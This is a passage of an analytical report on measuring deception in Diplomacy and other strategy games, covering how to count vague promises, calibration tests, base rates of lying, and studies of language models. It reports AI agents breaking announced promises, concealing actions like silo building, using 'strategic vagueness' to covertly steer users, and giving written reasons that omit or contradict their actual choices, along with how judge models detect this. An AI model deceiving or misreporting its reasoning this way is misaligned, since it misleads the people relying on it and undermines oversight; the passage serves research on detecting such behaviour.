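| Vague statements only | 6 of 60 (10%) | 4 of 90 (4%) |

Counting everything, A betrays twice as often as B. Counting firm promises only, B looks much worse.

A researcher could compromise by giving each vague statement a weight *w* between 0 and 1, both when counting promises and when counting breaches:

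A's rate = (12 + 6*w*) / (40 + 60*w*)

B's rate = (5 + 4*w*) / (10 + 90*w*)

| Weight of a vague statement | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 29% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 13% |
| 1 | 18% | 9% |

The two rates are equal, at about 27%, when *w* is about 0.11. With any larger weight, A looks worse. A researcher who counts a vague statement as a quarter of a firm promise would therefore rank the agents in the same order as one who counts it in full. B makes nine vague statements for every firm one, so even a small weight on each has a large combined effect on its rate.

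Players who know the rule can exploit it. If A had written "I have no plans against you" in place of the 12 firm promises it later broke, its rate for firm promises would be 0 of 28. If the researcher counts every message, B could lower its rate by sending more friendly ones.

Separate rates make both tricks easier to see, but they can be based on small samples. The 95% confidence interval for B's firm promises runs from about 24% to 76%, and A's runs from about 18% to 45%, so the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

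The mix of promises can reverse a ranking in real data too. In the games that Duffy and colleagues studied, Kimi K2 broke about 51% of its promises and Mistral Small about 46%. If Mistral Small had made Kimi K2's mix of promises but still broken each type at its own rate, it would have broken about 55%. This estimate is rough because Mistral Small made few promises of joint attack, which were common in Kimi K2's mix.

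### Turning "probably" into a number

To weight a hedge by its strength, a researcher needs a number for it. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists median human judgments for many such phrases. "Probably" and "likely" are both 70%, "we believe" is 75%, and "better than even" is 60%. The spread for "probably" is about 13 percentage points either way.

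People disagree more about some other phrases. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a poll in which readings of "fair chance" ranged from 15% to 75%. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports on a quiz of more than 5,000 people, some of whom reversed their ranking of two phrases when they saw the pair again.

People also take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe, according to the review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). Turkey might therefore assign a higher probability to "Austria will probably attack you" than to "Austria will probably help you", even if it thought attacks and help were equally common.

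Language models and people mostly assign similar numbers to expressions of probability. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on eleven expressions and compared the answers with a benchmark drawn from 20 human studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but tended to give somewhat higher numbers. The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people. The eleven expressions included "probable" and "likely" but not "probably". However, *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989) found that phrases built on "probable" and "likely" have the same numerical meaning.

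A model may still use a word differently from how it defines it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human ratings of 115 phrases and used them to score the hedges in models' answers to test questions. The ratings helped predict which answers were correct in seven of eight tests, but did worse than chance in the other, with GPT-4o on school maths problems. The researchers improved their predictions by learning each phrase's score from how often answers containing it were right.

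Setting the probability of a hedge from the sender's own record would defeat the purpose of a test for honesty. If Russia followed through on 40% of its "probably" messages, its "probably" would count as about 40%, and Russia would look accurate however badly it had misled Turkey. The number should come from what recipients understand the word to mean. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* scores political forecasts this way, using the probability a reader infers from imprecise wording.

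### Testing "probably" over many turns

Weighting penalises honest uncertainty even when the weight matches the sender's confidence. Suppose Russia writes "Probably Rumania" only when it is 70% sure, and sends the fleet elsewhere 30% of the time. A weight of 0.7 multiplies the counts of promises and broken promises alike, so Russia's betrayal rate on these messages is still 30%, although it never misstated its plans.

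A fairer test is whether Russia follows through as often as the word implies. Forecasters call this calibration. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 75% of the events given a 75% chance will happen (*Policy Options*). Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found good calibration in more than 1,500 intelligence forecasts made over about six years.

Forecasts expressed in words can pass the same test, but many are too vague to score. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) started with 3,622 forecasts but could convert the wording of only 2,013 into numbers. Those were well calibrated, if somewhat underconfident. The other 44% were excluded from the analysis, and that share might be even larger in Diplomacy, where players often have reasons to be unclear.

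Suppose that "probably" means 70% and that Russia sends Turkey 20 messages naming a probable order. An honest Russia would follow through about 14 times on average. If it does so only 8 times, the chance of a result that low is the sum of the chances of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8:

P(8 or fewer) = Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(20 − *k*), for *k* = 0 to 8, ≈ 0.005

That chance is about 0.5%, so bad luck is a poor explanation. Russia may have been lying or may have overestimated how firm its plans were. A researcher who tests many players should also expect some false alarms, since the chance that at least one of 20 honest players does this badly is about 10%.

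To calculate a Brier score, the researcher takes the probability stated in each message, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. In an example from *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, a forecaster who gives Syria's president Assad a 60% chance of staying in power scores 0.16 if he stays and 0.36 if he falls.

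With "probably" at 70%, each message Russia follows through on scores 0.09 and each one it doesn't scores 0.49. Following through 8 times in 20 gives an average of 0.33, while 14 times gives 0.21. A player whose messages all amount to "fifty-fifty" always scores 0.25. If firm promises count as 100%, a player who breaks one in ten scores 0.10. Hedging everything therefore can't give a player a very good Brier score, though it can give them a very good betrayal rate if that rate ignores hedges.

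However, Russia chooses its own orders, while a forecaster usually can't control the event. Russia could follow through on 14 messages that hardly matter and use the other six to ruin Turkey. It would still be perfectly calibrated and have the same Brier score as an honest player.

The 0.5% figure also depends heavily on what "probably" means. If it means 60%, the chance of 8 or fewer rises to about 6%. If it means only "more likely than not", the chance could be as high as 25%. An honest player may also use the word for a wide range of probabilities. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts to match common verbal expressions. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate, which suggests that a single word can cover probabilities worth distinguishing.

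A single game may contain only a few usable messages. If Russia follows through on two out of five, its follow-through rate is 40%, but an honest player would do that badly about 16% of the time. Twenty messages may provide no more evidence than five if they aren't independent. Russia might make five plans, describe each as probable for four turns in a row, then carry out two and abandon three. That gives 8 matches in 20 messages, but Russia made only five decisions.

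Players can also change their behaviour during a game. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had language models announce their actions before each round of several economic games. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Claude Opus 4.6 broke all of its announcements in the first round but only 6% in the second, so an average over the two rounds would not describe its behaviour in either.

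### How long "no plans against you" lasts

Turkey will take "I have no plans against you" as an assurance, but the message gives no probability and no end date. To score it as an assurance, a researcher has to choose a window, the number of turns during which a hostile order counts against the message.

Suppose two versions of Russia both send this message before spring 1901. One is already planning an attack. It holds its fleet in Sevastopol in spring and enters the Black Sea in autumn. The other is sincere. It moves the fleet to Rumania and leaves it there until Turkey helps Austria attack Rumania in spring 1902, then enters the Black Sea that autumn. In this example, the researcher counts any Russian move into the Black Sea as hostile.

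| Window | Planned attack, autumn 1901 | Change of mind, autumn 1902 |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | Kept | Kept |
| Two turns | Broken | Kept |
| Four turns | Broken | Broken |

The two-turn window gives the right answers here only because of the dates. A patient attacker could wait until 1902, and a sincere player could have good reason to change its mind by autumn 1901.

Longer windows catch more of the attackers who wait, but they also give honest players more time to change their minds. If a sincere player has a 10% chance each turn of finding a good reason to attack, the player's assurance will fail 10% of the time with a one-turn window, 19% with two turns and 34% with four.

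Repeated assurances make the effect larger. Suppose Russia tells Turkey before each of four turns that it has no plans to attack, then attacks on the fourth. The attack contradicts one of the four messages with a one-turn window, two with a two-turn window and all four with a four-turn window, so the betrayal rate is 25%, 50% or 100%.

The one-turn window that Duffy and colleagues use is the easiest to defend because it stays closest to the wording. To catch slower betrayals, a researcher could report how many assurances remain uncontradicted after one, two and four turns, so readers can see when the attacks came.

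A longer window should close early if Russia withdraws its assurance before orders are due, or if Turkey attacks first. Turkey can also release Russia from the assurance, but Austria can't do so on Turkey's behalf. Language models don't reliably distinguish between people who can release them from a promise and people who can't. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) reports that smaller models kept promises even after being released by the person they had promised, while larger ones dropped promises when anyone directly told them they could. Some apparent betrayals by models may therefore be mistakes about who can cancel a promise.

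### What a published betrayal rate should state

The betrayal rate depends on whether it is counted per message or per promise. Wongkamjan and colleagues report broken commitments in 0.57% to 1.5% of messages, depending on who was writing to whom. Duffy and colleagues report that models broke 35% to 51% of their promises. These figures can't show whether the models were less honest, because the first rate counts all messages, and most messages contain no promise.

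The choice of denominator can distort comparisons even within one study. Wongkamjan and colleagues count the lies people admitted telling Cicero and the lies they admitted telling each other, then divide both counts by all 7,395 messages that people sent. This gives rates of 3.7% and 0.6%, a sixfold difference. But people sent Cicero more than twice as many messages as they sent each other. Dividing each count by the messages sent to that kind of recipient gives about 5.3% and 2.0%, less than a threefold difference.

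The betrayal rate also depends on whether the rule counts promises that a player had no chance to break. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigned public promises to nine models, which broke them in 56.6% of scenarios. To compare types of lie, it counted only the situations in which each type was possible. In Diplomacy, Turkey may tell England in spring 1901 that it has no plans against it, but no Turkish unit can attack England that turn. Counting such assurances as kept promises makes Turkey look more reliable, though they are not evidence of restraint.

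A published rate should also be accompanied by the share of statements that were vague, the rule for scoring hedges, and the window of turns checked. If the rule assigns numbers to words, readers need to know the numbers and where they came from. Two sentences would cover most of this for agent A: "A broke 12 of its 40 firm promises (30%), and its orders contradicted 6 of its 60 vague statements (10%). We classed every hedged promise as vague and checked each statement against the next turn's orders only."

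## Does vagueness count as evidence of deceptive intent?

Reporting agent B's 90 vague statements separately doesn't settle whether B is hiding something or just writes that way. Vagueness is evidence of deception only if deceptive messages are vague more often than honest ones, and it is strong evidence only if they are vague much more often.

### How large the difference would have to be

Suppose Turkey wants to know how likely it is that a vague message from Russia is a lie. It needs two figures. One is the base rate, the share of all messages that are lies. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often vagueness appears in lies than in honest messages. The two combine as odds:

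odds that a vague message is a lie = odds that any message is a lie × likelihood ratio

The best source for the base rate of lying is *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), in which Diplomacy players labeled their own messages. In nine games, players marked 591 of 13,132 messages (4.5%) as lies, or one lie for about every 21 honest messages. If lies were twice as likely as honest messages to be vague, about 9% of vague messages would be lies. For half of vague messages to be lies, lies would have to be about 21 times as likely as honest messages to be vague.

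The base rate varies between games. In two other games that the researchers kept for testing, 207 of 2,475 messages were lies, or 8.4%.

| Likelihood ratio | Chance that a vague message is a lie, if 4.5% of all messages are | Chance if 8.4% are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 9% | 15% |
| 5 | 19% | 31% |
| 10 | 32% | 48% |
| 21 | 50% | 66% |

The ratio also can't be larger than 1 divided by the share of honest messages that are vague, a limit it reaches when every lie is vague. If 20% of honest messages are vague, the ratio can't exceed 5. At the lower base rate, a vague message would then have at most a 19% chance of being a lie.

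A ratio of 21 is possible only if fewer than 5% of honest messages are vague. That is hard to believe of Diplomacy, where honest players have many reasons to hedge and leave some detail out of most messages about moves. A narrower definition of vagueness, which ignored missing details that players can work out from the map, would allow a higher ratio but apply to fewer messages.

### What players' own labels show

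Peskov and colleagues ran their games through a chat program that held back each message until the sender had marked it as true or a lie. The recipient then marked whether they believed it. The players ranged from committed beginners to tournament veterans, and their 12 games produced 17,289 messages. Because senders labeled their messages as they wrote them, the labels record what they intended at the time rather than how they explained themselves later.

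The researchers asked players what a lie looks like, and the answers included evasiveness, short messages and too many qualifications. Many players evidently think vagueness is a warning sign.

The study doesn't test whether they are right. The researchers trained several models to predict lies from the words in a message. Words that profess sincerity, such as "sincerely" and "frankly", and words related to apologies were associated with lies. Casual forms of address such as "dude" were associated with truthful messages. Lies also contained more subjective language and more phrases that introduce reasons, such as "because" and "given that".

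None of these features isolates hedging. The word list for claims includes "I think" and "I believe", but also "clearly" and "proves that", so it counts tentative statements together with confident ones. The researchers also didn't measure how specific each message was.

The researchers' examples include both truthful and deceptive hedges. One player wrote truthfully, "we can probably come to a reasonable arrangement on cooperation." Another wrote, "I might be able to support you to Munich," which was a lie that both the recipient and the researchers' best model recognised.

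That second example fits the researchers' observation that people and models catch lies more easily when the liar is specific. Half of the lies that both caught contained the word "support", which was rare in the rest. But there were only ten such lies, so the observation rests on about five messages. It also concerns which lies get noticed, not how often liars are vague. If vague lies are harder to notice, players can't use the lies they have caught to judge how common vague ones are.

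Recipients weren't good at spotting lies of any kind. In the test games they caught 42 of the 207 lies, the best model caught 38, and both missed the same 137. The paper also states that people spot 88.3% of lies, but its other figures imply that this is their accuracy over all messages, most of which were honest and believed.

From the same figures, recipients suspected about 20% of lies and about 5.5% of honest messages, so suspicion was roughly 3.7 times as common for lies (the likelihood ratio). Since 8.4% of messages were lies, about a quarter of suspected messages were lies. Recipients had seen the whole conversation and the map, and could ask other players what they had heard. Vagueness alone is unlikely to be a much better sign of lying than suspicion based on all that information, although people may overlook a useful sign because they tend to trust what they are told.

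The data are public, so someone could measure the ratio for vagueness directly by labelling the messages for hedges and missing details. The 591 lies are enough to give a useful answer. For example, if 30% of them and 20% of the honest messages were vague, the ratio would be 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 1.7. A correct interval would be somewhat wider, because messages from the same player aren't independent.

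### How players write before a betrayal

In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) looked for warning signs in a larger collection of 249 online games and 145,000 messages. They had no labels from the players, so they identified friendships and betrayals from the orders. Two players counted as friends if they had supported each other's units repeatedly over at least three seasons. A betrayal was a friendship that ended in at least two hostile acts, such as an invasion. The researchers didn't count two moves into the same empty province as hostile, because allies sometimes arrange a bounce.

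"Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal" matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length and compared the messages players sent while still cooperating. Future betrayers expressed more positive sentiment than players in the matched friendships. They were also slightly more polite than their victims, though this difference was not statistically significant. Victims used more planning words, such as "next" and "thereafter", than their betrayers did.

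Shortly before the attack, the betrayer became even more positive but less polite. In an example from Niculae and colleagues, Germany proposes a detailed plan against Turkey and Italy. Austria replies, "Sounds like a perfect plan!" and then invades Germany.

Austria's reply briefly agrees to a clear proposal, so it is friendly but not especially vague. Betrayers use fewer planning words, which is closer to vagueness, since a player who doesn't expect an alliance to last has less reason to plan its future. But these words only show that a player is talking about a sequence of events, and a message like "Then we'll see what happens next" can contain two of them without committing the sender to anything.

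Two other results bear indirectly on hedging, and neither suggests that betrayers hedge more. The researchers found no significant difference between betrayals and lasting friendships in the use of phrases expressing opinion, accusation, suspicion and speculation. They also found that players who used more claim markers, which include "I think" and "I believe", were less likely to betray their partner right away. Both sets of phrases are too broad to show whether hedging itself is linked to betrayal.

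Using all its language features, their model distinguished seasons before a betrayal from seasons in lasting friendships with only 57% accuracy, compared with 52% for chance. If it was about equally accurate on both kinds, a prediction of betrayal had a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. A single feature such as hedging might do better in a direct test, but this result gives little reason to expect a ratio anywhere near 21.

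### Evidence from outside Diplomacy

A British television game show provides a closer test of vague promises. Two contestants talked, then each secretly chose to split a jackpot or steal it. If both chose to split, they shared the money. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. In *Malleable Lies* (2019), Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder sorted contestants' statements by whether they were explicit and whether they were unconditional. Contestants who made implicit or conditional statements were less likely to split than those who promised outright to do so.

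The researchers' explanation is that many people dislike lying, so those who plan to steal prefer words they can later interpret as true. "I want us both to go home happy" would suit such a contestant better than "I will split." This is good evidence that vagueness can be a sign of bad intent, but contestants on the show had few honest reasons to be vague. They had one simple choice, which didn't depend on anyone else's orders, and an honest contestant lost nothing by promising to split. In Diplomacy, a Russian player who hasn't heard back from Austria may have an honest reason to avoid a firm promise.

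Research on lying in general finds weaker links. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) combined earlier results on 158 possible signs of lying and found that liars gave less detail than people telling the truth, but only by about 0.3 standard deviations. If the amount of detail follows a bell curve in both groups, 62% of lies contain less detail than the typical honest statement, compared with 50% of honest statements, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. For statements as sparse as the bottom tenth of honest ones, the ratio is about 1.6.

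Missing detail and hedging may also differ as signs of deception. *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015) combined 44 studies that used software to analyse language, and found that liars didn't express more uncertainty than truth-tellers. Much of this research concerns accounts of past events, where a liar has to invent details that a truthful person remembers. A player who lies about a future order has nothing to invent, because "I will order Sevastopol to Rumania" is equally easy to write whether or not it is true.

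### Labels that decide the answer in advance

Measuring the ratio in Diplomacy requires knowing which messages were deceptive, and the definition used to label them can produce the result. In the games against Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues let players mark hedging about an alliance as deceptive. Players marked 318 messages as deceptive. Anyone who used those labels to test whether deceivers hedge would find that they do, partly because the instructions count some hedging as deception.

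A few mislabeled messages can make hedging look like evidence of deceptive intent when it isn't. Imagine 1,000 messages, of which 50 are lies, and suppose that 10% of the lies and 10% of the honest messages contain hedges. The likelihood ratio is 1, so hedging is no evidence of lying. Now suppose that players also mark ten honest but noncommittal remarks about alliances as deceptive. Hedges then appear in 15 of the 60 messages labeled as lies and 85 of the 940 labeled as honest, which raises the ratio to about 2.8.

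A narrow definition of lying can cause researchers to miss deception in vague messages. Peskov and colleagues told players that a person who lies typically says something they know to be false in order to deceive. The researchers meant their labels to cover strategic omissions too, but players had only two choices, neither specifically for true statements meant to mislead. A player controlling Russia who wrote "I have no plans against you" while leaving an attack open might reasonably have marked the message as true. If many players did so, the labels would hide the connection between vagueness and deception.

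Recipients' labels don't solve the problem. Among the 2,276 messages that people sent each other in the Cicero games, senders marked 45 as lies. Recipients suspected 162 messages, but only five of these were among the 45. A random pick of 162 messages would include about three of the 45 on average, and five or more about one time in five, so the recipients' result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

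Recipients' suspicions may also depend more on who sent a message than on what it contained. People suspected 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero, twice the rate for messages from other people, even though the detector flagged fewer broken commitments by Cicero. Players say they distrust evasive messages, so a researcher who treated suspicion as proof of deception would probably count vague messages as deceptive whether or not they were.

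### Evidence from language models

Researchers can control a language model's instructions, which avoids some of the problems with labels. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, studied ten ways a model might covertly influence its user. One, which they call "strategic vagueness", is the use of weasel words, equivocation and excessive hedging to preserve plausible deniability and steer the user's interpretation without making a claim that could be proved false.

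Researchers set up models to answer evasively when asked about AI and normally when asked about anything else. A second version did the same for questions about exercise. Because the researchers knew which answers were meant to be vague, they could check whether judge models recognised them. The table gives results for four judges that received a description of strategic vagueness beforehand.

| Judge | Evasive answers it caught | Ordinary answers it wrongly flagged |
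|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 88% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 0.5% |
| o3 | 49% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 did well. Gemma flagged nearly everything, so its verdicts were almost useless. Researchers using Gemma would therefore disagree widely with those using o3 about how often a model was vague.

People also found strategic vagueness harder to label than most categories. Three annotators labelled a sample of 40 answers, and their agreement on strategic vagueness was the second lowest of the ten categories, with a kappa of 0.59. Their majority verdict still matched the intended label every time.

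These results show that a good judge can recognise evasive answers, but not that it can tell strategic vagueness from honest vagueness. The comparison answers came from models behaving normally, not from models that were honestly unsure, and the vagueness was strategic only because the researchers had asked for it. In Diplomacy, a judge would have to tell whether Russia is hiding an attack or hasn't chosen its orders, and Russia could write exactly the same message in either case.

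Srivastav and colleagues also apply the base-rate argument to their own judges. When GPT-4.1 was told what to look for, it caught 88% of the planted behaviour across all ten categories and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary answers. At those rates, most of its flags would be right if half of the answers were manipulative, but only about 32% would be right if 5% were. When it had to look for manipulation in general, it caught 80% and wrongly flagged 19%, so only about 18% of its flags would be right if 5% of the answers were manipulative. A newer model, GPT-5.4, raised fewer false alarms in the general test but missed more of the planted behaviour.

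In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) compared messages with actions in a different strategy game. Fifteen language models played 54 two-player matches in which they could build mines and tanks, attack each other, and win by launching a nuclear weapon from a silo. On each turn, a model could take up to three actions and send its opponent a message. Ricci used keyword lists to check whether each message mentioned what the model was doing.

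| Action | Turns in which the message announced it |
|---|---|
| Launching the weapon | 48% |
| Producing tanks | 41% |
| Attacking | 22% |
| Building a silo | 14% |

Models sent a calm or economic message, such as "peaceful development continues", in 36% of the turns in which they built a silo. This could be concealment. The strongest sign of it is that models mentioned producing a tank, an equally routine action, about three times as often as building a silo.

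Ricci allows that a model may have forgotten to mention the silo, since messages were optional and it had other actions to plan. The keyword lists can also miss indirect references, and a message about mines might have accurately described another action that turn.

The players were also open enemies, so they had no reason to expect each other to announce a nuclear silo. In Diplomacy, if Turkey and Russia have been coordinating their moves, Turkey has more reason to expect Russia to mention its fleet, so Russia's silence is more informative.

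### Three ways to treat vague messages

Researchers could count vagueness as deception, treat it as a weak sign, or ignore it when judging intent.

One argument for counting vagueness as deception is that vague assurances can do as much damage as false ones. In one of the games that Peskov and colleagues describe, England, France and Russia all gave Germany false assurances and then attacked it together. Germany would have been no better off if each assurance had been too vague to break. Ignoring vague messages also gives players a reason to write them. And deception is broader than lying, so the lack of a false statement doesn't rule it out.

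Counting every vague message as deceptive treats the effect on the listener as proof of what the speaker intended. Suppose that 4.5% of 1,000 messages are lies, and that 40% of lies and 20% of honest messages are vague. A researcher using this approach would correctly identify 18 lies, miss the other 27, and wrongly label 191 honest messages as deceptive.

The game-show results suggest that vagueness carries some information when an honest player could easily have been clear. Researchers could still sensibly give it no weight when they publish an accusation or calculate a betrayal rate. They could argue that nobody has measured its likelihood ratio in Diplomacy, that the ratio is probably small, and that any guess will favour players with a blunt style. These arguments don't show that vagueness is no evidence at all, because an unmeasured ratio isn't the same as a ratio of 1.

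The evidence best supports treating vagueness as a weak sign of lying. A ratio of 1.5 would raise the chance of a lie from 4.5% to about 7%, which might justify a closer look at Russia's other messages but not much more. Researchers also shouldn't multiply the ratios for several related signs as if they were independent. A short message, a hedge and a missing destination may all have the same cause, such as a player typing in a hurry, and counting each separately would make an ordinary message look like strong evidence of a lie.

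### A narrower rule

Vagueness would be better evidence if researchers looked only at cases in which honest players are seldom vague. For example, a rule could flag a message only when the sender is being less precise than usual, the recipient had asked a direct question, and an honest sender would have had little to lose by answering precisely.

Each condition rules out some innocent explanations for vagueness. The first, comparing players with their own past messages, avoids penalising those who always write vaguely. The second excludes senders who haven't decided or have a good reason to keep a plan secret. The third makes it less likely that the sender forgot the subject or thought it unimportant.

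Suppose it is 1904 and Russia has usually told Turkey exactly where its southern fleet is going. Turkey asks, "Are you moving to the Black Sea this turn?" Russia replies, "I have no plans against you." This reply is more suspicious than the same message would have been in spring 1901, when Russia had no record of being specific and Turkey hadn't asked about the fleet.

The studies above give the rule a little support. Ricci compares silos with tanks, which is a comparison with the models' own habits. Peskov and colleagues describe a lie that their model missed when given only the message but detected when also given the preceding question. But one example is weak evidence, and none of the studies tested the three conditions together.

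The rule works differently for different kinds of player.

| Russia's situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Plans to attack and is suddenly vague | Flagged correctly |
| Plans to attack but has always been vague | Missed, because nothing has changed |
| Plans to attack and answers "No, I'm holding" | Not flagged, but the orders will show a broken commitment |
| Is honestly waiting for a private reply from Austria | Flagged wrongly, unless the researcher knows about the talks |

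The third row shows an advantage of asking directly, since an attacker who wants to avoid looking evasive has to give a definite answer, which a researcher can check. The second row is more worrying, because an attacker who knows the rule can be vague from the first turn. That would make it harder for the attacker to arrange supports, but comparing their messages with their past habits would no longer work.

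The fourth row shows why the second condition is hard to apply. Whether Russia can easily be precise depends on what it knows and whom it is negotiating with, and Turkey can't see either. A researcher with the full log can see Russia's talks with Austria, but may still not know whether Russia had made up its mind.

A player's habits are also hard to establish from one game. Suppose Russia has given definite answers to all ten of Turkey's earlier questions. Russia might still give vague answers up to 26% of the time when honest, because a player with that rate would answer ten questions in a row definitely about one time in 20. If the honest rate were that high, the likelihood ratio couldn't exceed about 4. To show with the same confidence that the rate is low enough to allow a ratio of 21, a researcher would need more than 60 definite answers in a row.

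The required ratio may be lower for some questions, because lies aren't spread evenly across the map. Peskov and colleagues found that messages mentioning contested places such as Sevastopol and Budapest were more likely to be lies. If 20% of answers about the Black Sea were lies, a ratio of 4 would make a flagged answer as likely to be a lie as not.

Researchers can collect many more answers from language models by replaying the same turn. They could ask a model the same question 100 times when it has no plan to attack and 100 times when it has one. If it answered vaguely twice in the first set and 30 times in the second, vague answers would be 15 times as common when it planned to attack. A vague answer would then have about a 41% chance of being deceptive at a base rate of 4.5%, and a 79% chance at a base rate of 20%.

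## Evidence from outside the wording: plans, incentives and direct questions

Vague wording is at best a weak sign of deceit. To find out what Russia meant by "I have no plans against you", a researcher needs evidence from outside the message. The table lists four possible sources.

| Evidence | What the researcher needs | What it shows | Does it work if the message names no order? |
|---|---|---|---|
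| Private plans | A record of what the sender meant to do | Whether the message matched the plan | Yes, if the record covers the recipient |
| Incentives | A proposal that names orders, and a way to value positions | What each player would gain or lose from a betrayal | No |
| Required announcements | A rule that players must name an action before acting | Whether players did what they announced | The rule prevents such messages |
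| Direct questions | A follow-up question about a particular unit | An order to check, a refusal or an evasion | Yes |

### Private plans

For each message Cicero sent, its planning system first chose moves for Cicero and the recipient, and its language model then wrote text to fit them. A researcher with the log can therefore look up what Cicero was planning when it sent a message, even if the message names no order.

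Suppose Cicero plays Russia and tells Turkey, "Probably bouncing in the Black Sea." Its plan could be a bounce, with both fleets moving there, or it could be for Russia to enter unopposed while Turkey's fleet moves to Constantinople. Russia's order is the same in both plans, so the difference is in the move planned for Turkey.

Readers can also use the log to tell a lie from a change of mind, because Cicero revised its plan as new messages came in. If it planned to go to Rumania when it reassured Turkey and switched to the Black Sea afterwards, the reassurance was honest when sent. But the log lists moves without the reasons for them, so a planned move to the Black Sea could be an attack or a precaution. It also covers only the next few moves, so it won't include an attack that Russia intends for next year.

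The language models in Duffy and colleagues' games write their plans in words, so they can include reasons. Each model's private note covers which agreed moves it plans to carry out, its wider goals, and a label for every other power, from "Enemy" to "Ally". The invented examples below show how such a note could settle what Russia meant.

| Russia's private note | What it suggests about "I have no plans against you" |
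|---|---|
| "Turkey believes me. Fleet to the Black Sea while Ankara is unguarded." | Deceptive |
| "Fleet to the Black Sea in case Turkey tries the same." | Probably sincere, if Russia wants only to block |
| "Rumania this year, then Turkey once I have a second fleet." | Deceptive, although this turn's orders will look peaceful |
| "Undecided. Rumania if Austria stays out of Galicia." | Probably sincere |
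| "Fleet to Rumania." | Still unclear |

A note written after a message may not show whether the player was already planning to attack when they sent it. If Russia reassures Turkey, hears a rumour from Austria and then decides to attack, its note may look just like that of a player who was lying from the start. Researchers could avoid this by also asking for a note before each message.

A note may also omit a plan that matters, such as one against Turkey, because the instructions ask only for a concise statement about the coming turn. The labels help a little. If Russia writes to Turkey "I have no plans against you" but privately labels Turkey an enemy, the message is suspicious even without a planned move.

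It is harder to know whether a note describes what drives the orders. Duffy and colleagues include recent diary entries in the prompt for orders, which should help a model follow its plan. But they also ask the model to reason about its moves again, and their general instructions tell it to expand aggressively. A model could write down a peaceful plan in good faith and then find a better move.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* suggests how much written reasoning can omit. Shi and colleagues told each model what it had publicly announced, then asked it to choose an action and briefly give its reasons. They used GPT-5.1 to judge the reasons in 20,428 cases in which a model departed from its announcement. In 10,132 of these, about half, the reasons didn't mention the announcement. The share ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini.

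The researchers conclude that most of the models break promises without showing that they know it, but by their own counts, such cases make up more than half of the broken promises for only four of the nine models. That includes cases in which a model mentioned its announcement but didn't acknowledge departing from it.

In one of the study's examples, Qwen3-30B announced that it would catch no fish from a shared lake. It then wrote that catching more would violate its promise and concluded that zero was best, but the study records it as catching five. The mismatch may come from how the data were recorded, because the researchers sampled each decision five times and kept the most common answer, so the explanation could come from a different sample. Still, anyone who read only the explanation would have thought the model kept its word.

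A model has no obvious reason to invent a hostile plan in a private note, but it can easily leave one out. A note that admits a plan to attack is therefore much better evidence than one that doesn't mention an attack.

### Incentives

If there is no record of Russia's plans, a researcher can ask what Russia stood to gain by deceiving Turkey. CTRL-D, Wongkamjan and colleagues' detector in *Should I Trust You?*, does this using Cicero's value function, which estimates how well a player will do later in the game if the players give particular orders now.

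Suppose Turkey plans to hold its fleet in Ankara. Russia writes, "If you send Ankara to Constantinople, I'll order Sevastopol to Rumania." CTRL-D calculates three quantities from this offer:

- **Bait** is how much Turkey would gain by accepting, if Russia kept its word.
- **Switch** is how much Turkey would lose, having accepted, if Russia broke its word.
- **Edge** is how much Russia would gain from Turkey's acceptance, if Russia broke its word.

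In the formulas, *t* is Turkey's own plan and *t′* is the order Russia asks Turkey to give. Russia promises *r′* but might order *r* instead. The value of a pair of orders is *uT* for Turkey and *uR* for Russia.

```
Bait   = uT(t′, r′) − uT(t, r′)
Switch = uT(t′, r′) − uT(t′, r)
Edge   = uR(t′, r)  − uR(t, r)
```

The values in this example are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100. A dash marks a value that the formulas don't use.

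| Turkey's fleet | Russia's fleet | Value to Turkey | Value to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to Constantinople, as Russia asks | Moves to Rumania, as promised | 18 | – |
| Holds in Ankara, as planned | Moves to Rumania, as promised | 15 | – |
| Moves to Constantinople, as Russia asks | Moves to the Black Sea | 9 | 20 |
| Holds in Ankara, as planned | Moves to the Black Sea | – | 16 |

Bait is 18 − 15 = 3, so the offer is tempting. Switch is 18 − 9 = 9, so the offer would hurt Turkey if it were false. Edge is 20 − 16 = 4, so Russia would gain from the lie.

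Russia may still be honest, because many agreements that depend on trust let one side profit by breaking them. In the researchers' main test, CTRL-D raised its only false alarm over an offer like this. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its word.

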